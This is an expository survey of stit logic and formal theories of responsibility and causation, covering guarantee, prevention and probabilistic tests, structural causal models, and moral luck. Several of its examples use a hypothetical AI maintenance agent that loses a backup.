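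Apparent counterexamples are easy to find. Belnap and Perloff consider one from the world of *The Three Musketeers*. Porthos can use the friends' few coins to repay a debt, and Athos can use them to buy meals, but there isn't enough money for both. They reply that this relies on a loose sense of "can". If the two choose at exactly the same time, and Porthos really can ensure that the debt is repaid, then Athos cannot ensure that there will be meals, because he needs Porthos not to use the coins. Similarly, two programs can both request the last free space on a disk, but neither can ensure that it gets the space. The reply works, but it requires redescribing many ordinary abilities as abilities to try.

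Independence implies that no agent can deliberatively see to it that another agent deliberatively sees to something. Suppose the administrator's choice guaranteed that the maintenance agent deliberatively sees to the loss of the backup. By independence, the administrator's choice cell overlaps with every one of the agent's cells. The agent would then see to the loss whichever option it took, so the backup would be gone on every history. The loss would therefore already be settled, and the agent could not deliberatively see to it.

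Chellas thought it "bizarre to deny" that one agent can see to it that another sees to something. Belnap and Perloff agree that people say such things but think the sentences mean something else. When Queen Anne sees to it that d'Artagnan retrieves her diamonds, she guarantees only that he is obliged to retrieve them. When Cardinal Richelieu sees to it that a prisoner spies on his own wife, he guarantees only that the man will either spy or go back to his cell. In other cases, a person makes it very likely that someone else will act.

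The same goes for a company that instructs its agent to clear a disk. The company sees to it that the agent has a task, and the agent may then see to it that the disk is clear. The company could guarantee the result by leaving the agent only one option, but then clearing the disk would no longer be the agent's doing in the stit sense. Preventing an action is easier: if an administrator withdraws the agent's permission to delete at 1 a.m., the administrator sees to it that the agent will not see to a deletion at 2 a.m.

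Sergot treats independence as a technical requirement that logicians could easily do without, and has found no convincing justification for it in the literature. Some combination of choices happens at every moment, but independence is the much stronger claim that every combination could have happened. Sergot gives an example, easily drawn as a tree, in which either of two agents can move but they cannot both move at once. People who model real events, including Belnap and Perloff, also often treat a sequence of acts as simultaneous because the order seems unimportant. One act in such a model may well depend on another, and if it does, independence is the wrong assumption. Independence is also questionable for copies of one AI model, which may be bound to choose alike.

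### The jumper and the screamer

Giving up independence creates its own problem, which Sergot illustrates with a person standing on top of a high building. The person may or may not jump, and a jump is certain to be fatal. A sniper can shoot only if the person jumps.

| What the person on the roof does | What the sniper does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jumps | Shoots | Death |
| Jumps | Does not shoot | Death |
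| Does not jump | Does not shoot | Survival |

The sniper's cell for shooting contains only the history in the top row. Shooting therefore guarantees the death, which was not already settled, so the sniper sees to it. The jumper sees to it too, and this may seem acceptable.

A variant of the case replaces the sniper with an onlooker who may scream in alarm if the person jumps and otherwise stays silent. The tree is the same except for the labels. The onlooker's cell for screaming contains a single history, on which the person dies, so on that history the onlooker sees to the death by screaming.

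Sergot then reverses the story. This time the person on the roof reacts to the onlooker, and a scream always triggers a jump, though the person may also jump without one. The tree is the same, but now it seems quite reasonable to attribute the death to the onlooker.

Choice cells record which acts can occur together, but not which act depended on which. In all the stories about the onlooker, every history with a scream also has a jump, whether the jump led to the scream or the scream led to the jump. A similar mistake could easily arise with software. Suppose a monitoring program can raise an alarm only when someone has deleted a backup. If a model treats the deletion and the alarm as simultaneous, raising the alarm guarantees that the backup is gone, so the monitoring program counts as having seen to the loss.

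An agent can also cause an outcome without guaranteeing it. *Where Responsibility Takes You* (Canavotto, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who shoots Dan dead while Beth stands by, petrified with fear. Beth could have knocked Alice's arm aside, so Alice's choice to shoot did not guarantee Dan's death. Alice therefore does not see to his death, although she clearly causes it.

The maintenance agent is in Alice's position. It does not see to the loss of the backup, because the administrator could have locked the disk. If the administrator had been asleep, with no choice to make, the same command would have guaranteed the loss, and the agent alone would have seen to it. This is a serious defect in a test for AI agents, because the more people a company employs to watch its agents and step in, the fewer outcomes it could attribute to the agents under it, even when nobody stepped in.

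### Putting the acts in order

One way to deal with the screamer is to keep the stit definitions but split the single moment in the tree into two, as Sergot does. If the person jumps before the onlooker reacts, the jump guarantees the death at the earlier moment, when the death was not yet settled. By the time the onlooker chooses whether to scream, every remaining history contains the death. Screaming then fails the freedom condition, so only the jumper sees to the death.

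If the scream comes first and always triggers a jump, the result is reversed. The onlooker's choice to scream guarantees the death, because it leaves the person on the roof with only one option. But if the onlooker stays silent and the person jumps anyway, the jumper brings about the death. Independence holds at each moment of both trees, so defenders of independence can use this repair too.

The order of the acts does not settle every case. The sniper also acts after the jump, when the death is already certain, and so gets no more credit than the onlooker, even if the bullet killed the person. An investigator could ask instead who saw to it that the person died before reaching the ground, but would need a reason to pick that outcome. Ordering the acts doesn't help with Alice and Beth either, because Beth could have intervened at the same moment as the shot. A later chance to intervene causes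 the same difficulty. If the administrator can restore deleted files until 3 a.m., a deletion at 2 does not guarantee that the backup will be gone at 9.

Sergot adds that ordering the acts does not always solve the problem, because there are many ways to refine a tree and sometimes good reasons to treat successive acts as one step.

### What would have happened without interference?

Canavotto, Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets developed a version of stit that handles the case of Alice and Beth. It labels choices with types of action, such as "Alice shoots Dan", and lists which types oppose which. One type opposes another if doing it would generally interfere with the other, as knocking Alice's arm would interfere with her shooting.

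An outcome is an expected result of an action if, among the histories through the moment, it occurs on every one where the agent does that action and nothing opposes it. Canavotto uses this notion to define three grades of causal responsibility, which concern what an agent caused, not what it intended or knew.

| Grade | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Potential responsibility | The outcome happened, was not already settled and was an expected result of the agent's action |
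| Plain responsibility | The same, and the agent had another option and its action passes the NESS test |
| Strong responsibility | The same as potential responsibility, and the agent had another option and its action passes the but-for test |

Alice is responsible in all three ways. Her shooting would result in Dan's death if nobody interfered, and Dan would have lived if she had not shot. Beth's standing still also passes the but-for and NESS tests, since Dan would have lived if she had moved. But one would not expect standing still to result in a death, so Beth is not responsible in any of the three ways. Canavotto notes that this result agrees with Anglo-American criminal law, which generally punishes a failure to act only if the person had a duty to act.

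The same reasoning applies to the maintenance agent as to Alice. Locking the disk opposes deleting the folder, and in every history where nothing opposes the deletion, the backup is lost. The agent is therefore responsible for the loss whether or not an administrator was awake. This seems right, and it removes the defect about oversight.

The results for groups are more debatable. If Alice and Carl each fire a shot that would have killed Dan by itself, each is plainly but not strongly responsible, and the pair is not responsible in either sense. If it takes both of them to push Dan off a cliff, the pair is strongly and plainly responsible, but neither person is individually responsible, because one push was not expected to kill. If three people push and any two pushes are enough, each pair is plainly responsible, but no individual is, nor is the group of three. In Sergot's terms, everyone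 who fired or pushed in these examples is a contributor.

Canavotto defends the pattern on the grounds that it assigns responsibility to a group only when no member stands out as a substantial contributor. The pattern would be awkward for a company that requires two programs to approve each deletion, because neither program would be individually responsible for a lost backup, even though either could have prevented the loss by refusing approval.

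The method also depends on a hand-written list of which actions oppose each other. Canavotto considers this a strength, because it separates telling a causal story from justifying it. But if the list omits that locking opposes deleting, the agent no longer counts as even potentially responsible, and the logic will not reveal the omission. In this form the theory covers only simultaneous actions that take one step, and it keeps the independence assumption. It therefore solves the problem of Alice and Beth, but the screamer case needs another method.

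### Structural causal models

Most recent definitions of causes in particular cases start from dependence, which the tree lacks. Streit observes in *Responsibility in NonProbabilistic STIT* that stit logics support some reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, but cannot fully express causal reasoning the way structural causal models can.

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Some variables take their values from outside the model, and each of the others has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. For the jumper and the screamer, let J be 1 if the person jumps, S be 1 if the onlooker screams and D be 1 if the person dies. If the onlooker is someone who screams at the sight of a jump, the equations are:

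> S := J
>
> D := J

An intervention tests what depends on a variable by replacing its equation with a fixed value and recalculating the other variables. Setting S to 0 silences the onlooker but leaves J and D at 1, so the person still dies. Setting J to 0 prevents both the scream and the death. If the scream had triggered the jump, J's equation would have been J := S, and silencing the onlooker would have prevented the death. The two stories share a tree but have different equations, and each set of equations gives the right answer.

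The simple but-for test can still fail when it is applied using interventions. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is also perfect, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown. This is preemption, in which one cause takes effect before a backup cause can. Halpern and Pearl describe a similar case in *Causes and Explanations*. If fire A destroys a house just before fire B would have done so, many juries would find fire A to be the actual cause.

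Halpern's version of the definition has three conditions. Here X may be one variable or several, and x is its actual value.

> X = x is an **actual cause** of an outcome if:
>
> 1. X = x and the outcome both occurred;
> 2. for some other value of X, the outcome would not have occurred, with some (or no) other variables held at their actual values; and
> 3. no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

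Applying this to the bottle requires variables for whether each rock hits it. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. Billy's rock did not hit, and condition 2 allows us to hold that fact fixed while we ask what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown. Neither rock would have hit and the bottle would have survived, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because without it Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, whichever other facts we hold fixed.

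The sniper whose bullet kills the falling jumper is like Suzy. The jumper did not die from hitting the ground. If we hold that fixed and remove the shot, the jumper survives, so the shot is a cause of death. The jump is also a cause, because without it there would have been no shot. Ordering the acts in time could not identify the shot as a cause, since the death was already certain when the sniper fired.

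When two people each press a button and either press would have been enough, Halpern's definition counts the two presses together as the cause. Each press is part of that cause but not a cause by itself. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have been enough to start. Under the earlier Halpern-Pearl definition, as *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains, the lightning and the match are each a cause. The two definitions differ less than they seem to, because Halpern's cause corresponds to the minimal necessary group {a, b} in the table of bombs, and the earlier definition picks out the members of that group individually. Later work has brought the two traditions closer still. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), Sander Beckers has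 based actual causation on sufficient sets in the style of the NESS test, and in 2025 he extended the account to nondeterministic models.

As with the list of oppositions, the result depends heavily on the choices of the person who builds the model. If the model leaves out the variables for the rocks hitting the bottle, Suzy and Billy play identical roles and no definition could tell them apart. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition of causation is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that it is useful. His definition applies only to models without feedback, in which no variable affects itself through a chain of others, so if two AI agents answer each other's messages, the model needs a separate variable for each message.

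In a structural model of the lost backup, the deletion and the administrator's failure to lock the disk are both but-for causes, because changing either would have saved the backup. The equations do not distinguish acts from failures to act. They also do not show what options anyone had, since an intervention sets the agent's choice from outside, whether or not the agent could have chosen differently.

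### Combining causes with choices

Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, try to supply the missing options by turning a structural model into a game. They mark some of the variables as agents' choices, and each agent moves after the agents whose choices affect its own. Their main result is that a group's choice of actions is a cause of an outcome, in Halpern's sense, if and only if the group had a strategy to avoid the outcome while the other agents followed the model's equations.

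The example is a car with a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. An obstacle is ahead and the driver is distracted. The detector signals to the assistant, which brakes, and there is no collision. Without the signal, neither the assistant nor the driver would have braked. The detector's signal and the assistant's braking are therefore each but-for causes of the safe outcome. In the game, the detector and the driver move first and the assistant moves after them, an order that a single stit moment cannot represent.

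The proviso about the other agents matters because the assistant can avoid a safe outcome by not braking only if the driver stays distracted, as the model assumes. Stit concerns what a choice guarantees whatever the others do at that moment, whereas this result concerns what a group could have changed given what the others were going to do. The latter is usually closer to what people want to know when they investigate after the event.

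An agent that could have prevented an outcome did not necessarily cause it. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance separate the two in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, where several agents move at once over a series of steps. They identify causes by finding the smallest sets of moves that would have been enough to produce the outcome if the other moves in that step had been replaced by waiting. This test requires less than stit does, and a move can still count as a cause when someone could have intervened but didn't.

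In their main example, two killers each put half a lethal dose of poison in a drink. A waiter serves the drink, and a guard does nothing. The waiter is a cause of the attempted murder but could not have prevented it, because one of the killers would have served the drink if the waiter hadn't. The guard could have prevented it, but this account does not count doing nothing as a cause. Only the killers, as a pair, caused the attempt and could also have prevented it.

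By the same reasoning, the maintenance agent caused the loss of the backup and could have prevented it, while the administrator could have prevented it but did not cause it. Someone who thinks the administrator had a duty to watch the disk may want to count the failure to lock it as a cause too, as a structural model does. The accounts that put causation into the model disagree about the administrator but agree that the agent's deletion was a cause.

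## What if the choice only made the outcome more likely?

Deleting a file is nearly certain to work, but the results of most actions depend partly on chance. Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, gives the example of someone who tries to open a door, thinking nobody is behind it, while a person on the other side holds it shut. If agents see to an outcome only when their choice guarantees it, they see to very few outcomes. This rule also treats compressing the folder the same as leaving it alone, even though compressing was ten times as risky.

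### The vase in the rain

Sergot illustrates the problem with a precious vase. In Streit's version, Alice and Bob can each carry the vase outside, where rain would ruin it. Nobody controls the rain. Alice carries the vase out, Bob does nothing, and it rains. Most people would say that Alice ruined the vase, but her choice did not guarantee the damage, because it might not have rained.

Sergot rejects two simple versions of the obvious fix, which is to ask what would have happened if Alice had acted differently. The first requires that the vase would certainly have survived. This clears Alice, because Bob might have carried the vase out instead. The second, which Ingmar Pörn mentioned in 1977, requires only that the vase might have survived. This makes Bob responsible as well as Alice, because if Bob had also carried the vase, it might not have rained, and the vase would then have survived.

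Better tests depend on the options an agent had. In the formulas below, G is an agent or a group, Ag is the group of all agents, and Ag∖G is everyone outside G. [G]A means that G's choices guarantee A, as in the Chellas stit, and ⟨G⟩A means that G's choices leave A possible.

| Test | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantee | G's choice guaranteed A, and A was not already settled | [G]A ∧ ¬□A |
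| Prevention | A happened, and G had an option that would have guaranteed its absence | A ∧ ◇[G]¬A |
| Prevention with others fixed | A happened, and G could have ensured its absence given what everyone else actually chose | A ∧ ⟨Ag∖G⟩[Ag]¬A |

The guarantee test is the deliberative stit. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) proposes the prevention test as a definition of blameworthiness. It starts from a real case in California, in which a four-year-old boy accidentally shot and killed his two-year-old cousin. The police arrested the girl's grandfather for possessing a gun despite an earlier conviction, and for endangering a child. On Naumov and Tao's analysis, possessing the gun guaranteed that the grandfather broke the law. Nothing he did guaranteed the death, but he could have prevented it by locking the gun away. Their model has three possible courses of events: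 he hides the gun and the girl lives, he leaves it out and she lives, or he leaves it out and she dies. He is to blame for a death only in the third.

This handles chance well when one person controls the risk, but it fails in the vase example. Alice could not have guaranteed that the vase stayed dry, because Bob might have carried it out. Sergot solves this by holding Bob's actual choice fixed. Since Bob left the vase alone, Alice could have kept it dry by doing the same, so she is responsible. Bob is not responsible, because once Alice had carried the vase out, he could not have kept it dry.

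If every combination of choices is possible, anyone who passes the prevention test also passes Sergot's test, because the option that would have prevented the outcome was compatible with whatever the others did. But someone can pass Sergot's test and fail the prevention test, as in the vase example.

All three tests assume a single round of choices. In *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes*, Shi and Naumov (2025) consider decisions made one after another and find that the prevention test extends fairly easily to these. Logicians have proposed two extensions of the guarantee test, but neither fully matches what people mean by responsibility.

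### Two shooters

Streit describes a case in which all three tests fail. Someone makes Alice and Bob shoot an innocent person, but each can secretly load either a bullet or a harmless blank. One bullet might kill the victim, and two certainly will. Both load bullets, and the victim dies.

Alice's bullet did not guarantee the death, because Bob might have loaded a blank and her shot alone might not have killed. She also had no option that guaranteed the victim's survival, since Bob's bullet might have been enough. She still fails the tests for responsibility if we hold Bob's choice fixed, because his bullet might have killed the victim even if she had fired a blank. Bob fails for the same reasons. As a pair they pass every test, but Streit thinks it clear that each shooter is also at least partly responsible as an individual, which seems right.

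Sergot has another formulation, which Streit does not discuss, that does catch the shooters. It asks whether the agent saw to it that the outcome *might* happen:

> A ∧ [G]⟨Ag⟩A ∧ ¬□⟨Ag⟩A

By loading a bullet, Alice guaranteed some risk of death whatever Bob did, and there would have been no risk if both had loaded blanks. Sergot applies the idea to a firing squad of eight whose shots all turn out to be fatal, although none was bound to be. Only the eight together could have ensured that the prisoner lived, but each individually saw to it that the prisoner might die. Sergot also proves that this formulation and his earlier test identify the same people if one collects the members of all the smallest groups that pass.

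The formulation still requires that the risk could have been zero. But the disk could fail whatever the maintenance agent did, so some risk of losing the backup was already unavoidable before 2 a.m. The agent could change only how large that risk was.

### Making the outcome less likely

Streit proposes that a person or group is responsible for an outcome if it happened and they had another option that made it less likely. To express this, he gives each history a positive weight. The chance of A given G's choice is then the weight of the histories in G's choice cell on which A is true, divided by the weight of the whole cell. Writing [G]ₖA for "given G's choice, the chance of A is k", there are two ways to state the test:

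> **Others' choices left open:** A ∧ [G]ₖA ∧ ◇[G]ₘA, where m < k
>
> **Others' choices held fixed:** A ∧ [Ag]ₖA ∧ ⟨Ag∖G⟩[Ag]ₘA, where m < k

Both versions give the expected answers for the vase and the shooters. Suppose that one bullet kills half the time, two bullets always kill, and Bob is equally likely to load a bullet or a blank. The chance of death is then 0.75 if Alice loads a bullet and 0.25 if she loads a blank. If we hold Bob's bullet fixed, the chances are 1 and 0.5. Either way, Alice could have made the death less likely by loading a blank.

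Streit's main result is that the earlier tests are limiting cases of these two, where the agent's actual choice made the outcome certain (k = 1) or the alternative choice would have made it impossible (m = 0).

| | Others' choices left open | Others' choices held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The actual choice made the outcome certain | Guarantee test | A test that Streit had not seen proposed before |
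| The alternative would have made the outcome impossible | Prevention test | Sergot's test |

Under the new test in the upper right corner, an agent is responsible if everyone's choices together guaranteed the outcome and the agent could have removed that guarantee by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. Each shooter is responsible under this test, but Alice is not responsible in the vase case, because the rain was never certain. Streit concludes that counterexamples cannot show which non-probabilistic test is best, since each one fails in some case involving chance.

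Whether an agent is responsible can still depend on whether we hold others' choices fixed or leave them open. Suppose the maintenance agent and another program each write to one of two disks, and a file is lost if they pick the same one. The other program picks disk 1 nine times in ten, so the agent picks disk 2, but this time the other program does too. The agent is responsible if we hold the other program's choice fixed, because it could have avoided the loss by picking disk 1. It is not responsible if we leave that choice open, because it had already taken the safer option. Streit suggests holding others' choices fixed when the agent knows what they will do and leaving them open when it does not. By that standard, the loss was bad luck, because the agent did not know which disk the other program would pick.

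Streit's principle also covers failures to act. If an administrator could have locked the disk but didn't, they made the loss more likely than it had to be, so they are responsible alongside the agent that deleted the folder.

However, Fenton-Glynn argues in *Probabilistic Actual Causation* that a choice can raise the chance of an outcome without causing it, and can also cause an outcome without raising its chance. As an example of the first, suppose the agent compresses the folder, the compressed copy is sound, and the disk then fails for an unrelated reason. Compressing raised the chance of loss, so the agent passes Streit's test, but the compression did not destroy anything.

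A choice can also cause an outcome while making it less likely. Suppose a faulty script runs every night, skipping compressed folders and destroying half of the others. The agent compresses the backup folder, and the copy turns out to be corrupt. Compressing lowered the chance of loss from 50% to 10%, yet it destroyed the backup. This is a probabilistic version of the preemption that structural causal models handle by holding intermediate events fixed. *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016) adapts that approach to probabilistic mechanisms. Streit's test is therefore better read as a test of whether the agent took an avoidable risk of something that then happened.

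### Chance of success

Broersen had put probabilities into stit logic earlier, with a different aim. His operator describes how likely a choice was to succeed, whether or not it did. For each option open to another agent, the acting agent has a degree of belief that the other agent will take it. Broersen allows "nature" to be one of these other agents, so a failing disk can appear in the model as one of nature's choices. The calculation has three steps:

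1. Take each state that could come next, given the acting agent's own choice.
2. Multiply together the probabilities of the others' choices that would lead to it.
3. Add up the results for all the states in which A is true.

The total is the chance of success of that choice with respect to A. The new operator sets a minimum for it:

> [α xstit≥c: A] is true at m/h if α's choice on h has a chance of success of at least c with respect to A.

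The condition is the ordinary guarantee when c = 1, and every choice meets it for every outcome when c = 0. When c is between 0 and 1, an agent can see to A with chance c and A may still not happen.

*A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes* (Broersen, 2014) gives an example with two agents. The first believes that the second will take its three options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One of the first agent's choices leads to outcome A if the second takes either of its two less likely options, so that choice has a 0.4 chance of success. Another leads to A only if the second takes the 0.3 option. If the first agent makes the better choice and the second takes its most likely option, the first has seen to A with a chance of at least 0.4, even though A does not occur.

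Certainty also weakens when an agent needs several results at once. If a choice has at least a c chance of bringing about A and at least a k chance of bringing about B, Broersen's logic guarantees only a c + k − 1 chance of bringing about both. If a clean-up command has a 0.95 chance of sparing each of ten files, the chance that it spares all ten may be as low as 0.5.

Requiring a minimum chance of success, rather than a guarantee, helps capture a kind of ability that strict stit misses. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) describes the philosopher Anthony Kenny's view that people are able to do something if they usually succeed when they try under normal conditions. On this view, an expert darts player is able to hit the bullseye, but a beginner who hits it once by luck is not. In stit logic, anyone who sees to something is able to see to it, so no one can do something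 once without being able to do it. Strict stit avoids crediting the beginner because the throw does not guarantee a hit, but it also fails to credit the expert for the same reason.

Broersen's operator can separate the expert from the beginner. If the expert hits the bullseye 60 times in 100 and the beginner twice, only the expert sees to a hit with a chance of at least 0.5. But the threshold is a matter of judgment, and you can't tell from one hit how likely it was. Researchers who test AI agents face the same problem when they split a score into skill and luck.

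### What counts as an attempt?

A low chance of success does not stop something from being an attempt. Someone who buys a lottery ticket is trying to win the jackpot. But it won't do to call every choice with some chance of success an attempt, because a ticket with a tiny chance of winning has a much larger chance of losing, and the buyer is not trying to lose. Tomasz Placek had already analyzed attempts within stit theory in *On Attempting* (2010). Broersen's solution is to compare the agent's options:

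> An agent **attempts** A if none of its other options has a higher chance of bringing about A, and at least one has a lower chance.

The second clause works like the freedom condition and ensures that no choice is an attempt at both A and its opposite. If an agent deliberatively sees to A in the strict sense, it also attempts A.

Broersen's definition does not mention what the agent wants, so whether an act counts as an attempt depends too heavily on which options are available. If the maintenance agent can delete the folder, compress it or leave it alone, compressing is not an attempt to lose the backup, because deleting is more likely to lose it. If an administrator then withdraws the agent's permission to delete, compressing becomes the option most likely to lose the backup. By Broersen's definition, an agent that compresses the folder to save space is now attempting to lose the backup.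 The definition is useful for ranking options, but it does not capture trying in the ordinary sense.

Another limitation is that the probabilities in Broersen's 2011 paper are the agent's own beliefs about what others are choosing. They need not match how often things actually happen, whereas Streit treats his probabilities as objective. Suppose the maintenance agent believes that compression fails only once in 1,000 cases and is therefore safer than leaving the folder on an old disk. In Broersen's sense, compressing the folder is then an attempt to preserve the backup. By Streit's test, the agent is responsible if the backup is lost, because leaving the folder alone was actually safer. Both descriptions seem accurate, since the agent meant well but was badly wrong about the risk.

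These beliefs are only about the choices that others make at the same moment. They do not cover an agent that does not know the folder holds a backup, or one that saves the backup by a lucky guess.

### Moral luck

Philosophers speak of moral luck when people receive more or less blame because of something outside their control. In Broersen's example, two men each drink ten beers and drive home carefully, knowing that it is risky. After a kilometer, the police stop one of them, measure a blood alcohol level of 0.15% and fine him 300 euros. The other man, with the same blood alcohol level, hits and kills a pedestrian after a kilometer, and a court convicts him of involuntary manslaughter. Both men took the same risk, so if people are responsible only for what they control, it is hard to see how one could be morally worse than the other.

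In Broersen's model, the driver believes he has a 0.4 chance of being stopped and a 0.1 chance of hitting someone. A moral rule against taking such a risk applies to the choice, so he breaks it even if he gets home without trouble. A legal rule, as Broersen models it, takes effect only if the bad outcome occurs. Broersen concludes that there is no moral luck, only legal luck, and that people confuse the two because the law influences their moral views.

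Broersen gives several reasons for the law to look at outcomes. Courts cannot see what people were thinking, and even the same alcohol level does not prove that two drivers took exactly the same risk. The public would also find it wrong for someone who killed a pedestrian to receive only a small fine. He accepts that this leaves some "scapegoat justice" in the law.

One of Broersen's formulas seems to contain a slip. He first defines a legal violation as taking a forbidden risk that turns out badly, but then replaces this with a shorter rule that he treats as equivalent, though it covers only choices that guarantee the bad outcome. Drunk driving does not guarantee that anyone will be hit, so under the shorter rule even the driver who killed the pedestrian would have done nothing illegal. The longer definition fits his example.

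Broersen's view implies that the company should judge the maintenance agent's decision to compress the folder the same way whether the backup survives, as it does on 90 nights in 100, or is lost, as it is on the other 10. That seems right for deciding whether to retrain the agent. But it does not settle whose doing a particular loss was, since on 90 of those nights there is no loss to attribute.

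### The lost backup under each test

The table shows the results of the tests for three nights when the company lost the backup, assuming that no other agent was involved and that the maintenance agent's beliefs about the risks were correct.

| Test | Agent deleted the folder | Agent compressed it | Agent left it alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the choice guarantee the loss? | Yes | No | No |
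| Could the agent have guaranteed that the backup survived? | No | No | No |
| Did the agent create a risk where there might have been none? | No | No | No |
| Did another option make the loss less likely? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Was the choice an attempt at the loss, in Broersen's sense? | Yes | No | No |
| Chance of loss | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Sergot's test gives the same answers as the prevention test here, because there are no other agents whose choices we could hold fixed. Neither test attributes the outcome to the agent on any of the three nights, because the disk might have failed anyway. Only Streit's comparison distinguishes compressing from leaving alone, but its answer is only yes or no, and would have been the same if compressing had raised the risk from 1 in 100 to 1.1 in 100.

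### How likely is it that compression made the difference?

A common way to measure the size of the difference is to ask what share of the risk came from the agent's choice:

> (0.10 − 0.01) / 0.10 = 0.9

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate what share of an illness among exposed people is due to the exposure. It is tempting to conclude that there is a 90% chance that the backup would have survived if the agent had left the folder alone. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this quantity the probability of necessity: given that the act and the outcome both occurred, how likely is it that the outcome would not have occurred without the act? They show that the formula gives the right answer only under certain assumptions. (The 90% in the case with no log was something else, the chance that the agent had deleted the folder at all.)

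One assumption is that there is no confounding, meaning that the nights when the agent compresses the folder are not riskier for some other reason. Suppose instead that the agent compresses the folder on half of all nights, mostly when the disk is in poor condition, and that leaving the folder alone on the nights it compresses would have lost the backup 5 times in 100. The records would still show a loss rate of 10 in 100 after compressing and 1 in 100 after leaving the folder alone. But the right comparison is between 10 and 5, so the share falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

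The other assumption is monotonicity, which here means that compression never saves a backup that would have been lost if the agent had left the folder alone. Suppose the agent compresses the folder on 100 nights and loses the backup on 10 of them. If it had left the folder alone on all 100 nights, it would have lost the backup once. If monotonicity holds, that one night is among the 10, so compression made the difference on the other 9 and the probability of necessity is 0.9. Without monotonicity, the one night could instead be among the 90 on which the backup survived, because compressing moved the data away from a damaged part of the disk. Then compression made the difference on all 10, and the probability is 1.

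Both possibilities depend on there being a fact about what would have happened on each night. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) consider irreducibly random mechanisms, for which there may be no such fact. If nothing hidden affects the result, leaving the folder alone would have given an independent 99 in 100 chance of survival, so the probability of necessity is 0.99. Monotonicity is too strict for such mechanisms, so Watson and Beckers propose the weaker assumption that the act never lowers the chance of the outcome, whatever the hidden conditions.

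| Assumption, if there is no confounding | Probability that the backup would have survived if the agent had left the folder alone |
| --- | --- |
| Compression never saves a backup that would otherwise have been lost | 0.9 |
| Compression never lowers the chance of loss, whatever the condition of the disk | Between 0.9 and about 0.999 |
| Pure chance, with no hidden causes | 0.99 |
| Nothing further | Between 0.9 and 1 |

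So without confounding, 0.9 is a safe minimum. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk. When there is no confounding, this implies that the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the harm. Compressing the folder multiplied the risk by ten, which easily meets that standard. With the confounding described above, it only doubled the risk, which falls just short of the standard.

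These figures are for an investigator who knows only that the agent compressed the folder and the backup is gone. Inspecting the disk could change them a great deal. If the disk is healthy and the compressed copy is corrupt, the backup would almost certainly have survived without the compression.

The probability of necessity is 0.99 for deleting, so it does little to distinguish deleting from compressing. The two acts differ much more in what Tian and Pearl call the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that an act would have destroyed the backup on a night when the agent left the folder alone and the backup survived. This is 1 for deleting. For compressing, under monotonicity and without confounding, it is 0.09/0.99, or about 0.09. Compressing was therefore probably necessary for the loss that occurred, but it would rarely have been enough to cause one.

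A high probability of necessity also doesn't mean the choice was bad. Suppose the agent left the folder alone and the disk failed. If the risks are pure chance, the backup would have had a 90 in 100 chance of surviving if the agent had compressed the folder instead. Leaving the folder alone therefore has a probability of necessity of 0.9 compared with compressing it, even though leaving it alone was the agent's safest option.

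## Must the agent know what its choice will do?

In stit theory, a beginner who hits the target with a lucky dart throw doesn't see to the hit, because the throw might have missed. But an agent can still see to an outcome that depends on luck if the luck comes before the choice. Suppose one player puts a coin under a cup, and another bets that it shows heads. If it does, the bet wins on every history in the bettor's choice cell, and a bet on tails would have lost. Both conditions hold, so the bettor deliberatively sees to the win, even though the bet was a guess.

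If the first player had tossed the coin after the bet, the bet would have guaranteed nothing. The bettor's odds are the same in both games, but in the original game the hidden coin was already settled when the bet was made. Stit treats whatever is settled as part of the situation, whether or not the agent can see it. *Doing Without Action Types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example about ability. Someone who picks one card from a face-down deck is able to pick the queen of diamonds, because one of the available choices guarantees it, but they don't know which choice that is.

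### Adding what the agent cannot tell apart

To represent ignorance, logicians link the moment/history pairs that an agent cannot tell apart.

> **K A** ("the agent knows that A") is true at m/h if A is true at every moment/history pair that the agent cannot tell apart from m/h.

The bettor can tell whether the coin shows heads or tails when it is in plain view, but not when it is under the cup. A good definition of being able to win *knowingly* should therefore cover the first case and not the second.

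Let W be "the bettor wins". One candidate is K◇[α]W, which means that the bettor knows that some available bet guarantees a win. This is too weak, because it is true even when the coin is hidden. The bettor still knows that one of the two bets wins, whichever way the coin lies.

The other candidate is Broersen's simpler combination, ◇K[α]W, which says that it is possible that the bettor knows that the chosen bet guarantees a win. This is false when the coin is hidden, as it should be. But in the models that John Horty and Eric Pacuit used, it is also false when the coin is visible, and here the two approaches differ. In their models, knowledge concerns only the moment, so an agent cannot tell apart any two histories through the same moment. A bettor who sees that the coin shows heads therefore cannot tell the history with a bet on heads from the one with a bet on tails, so even a bettor who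 bets on heads does not count as knowing that this bet wins.

*Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) solved this by adding action types. Unlike a choice cell, a type such as "bet on heads" can recur at different moments.

> **[α kstit: A]** is true at m/h if A is true on every history that passes through a moment α cannot tell apart from m and on which α performs the same type of action as on h.

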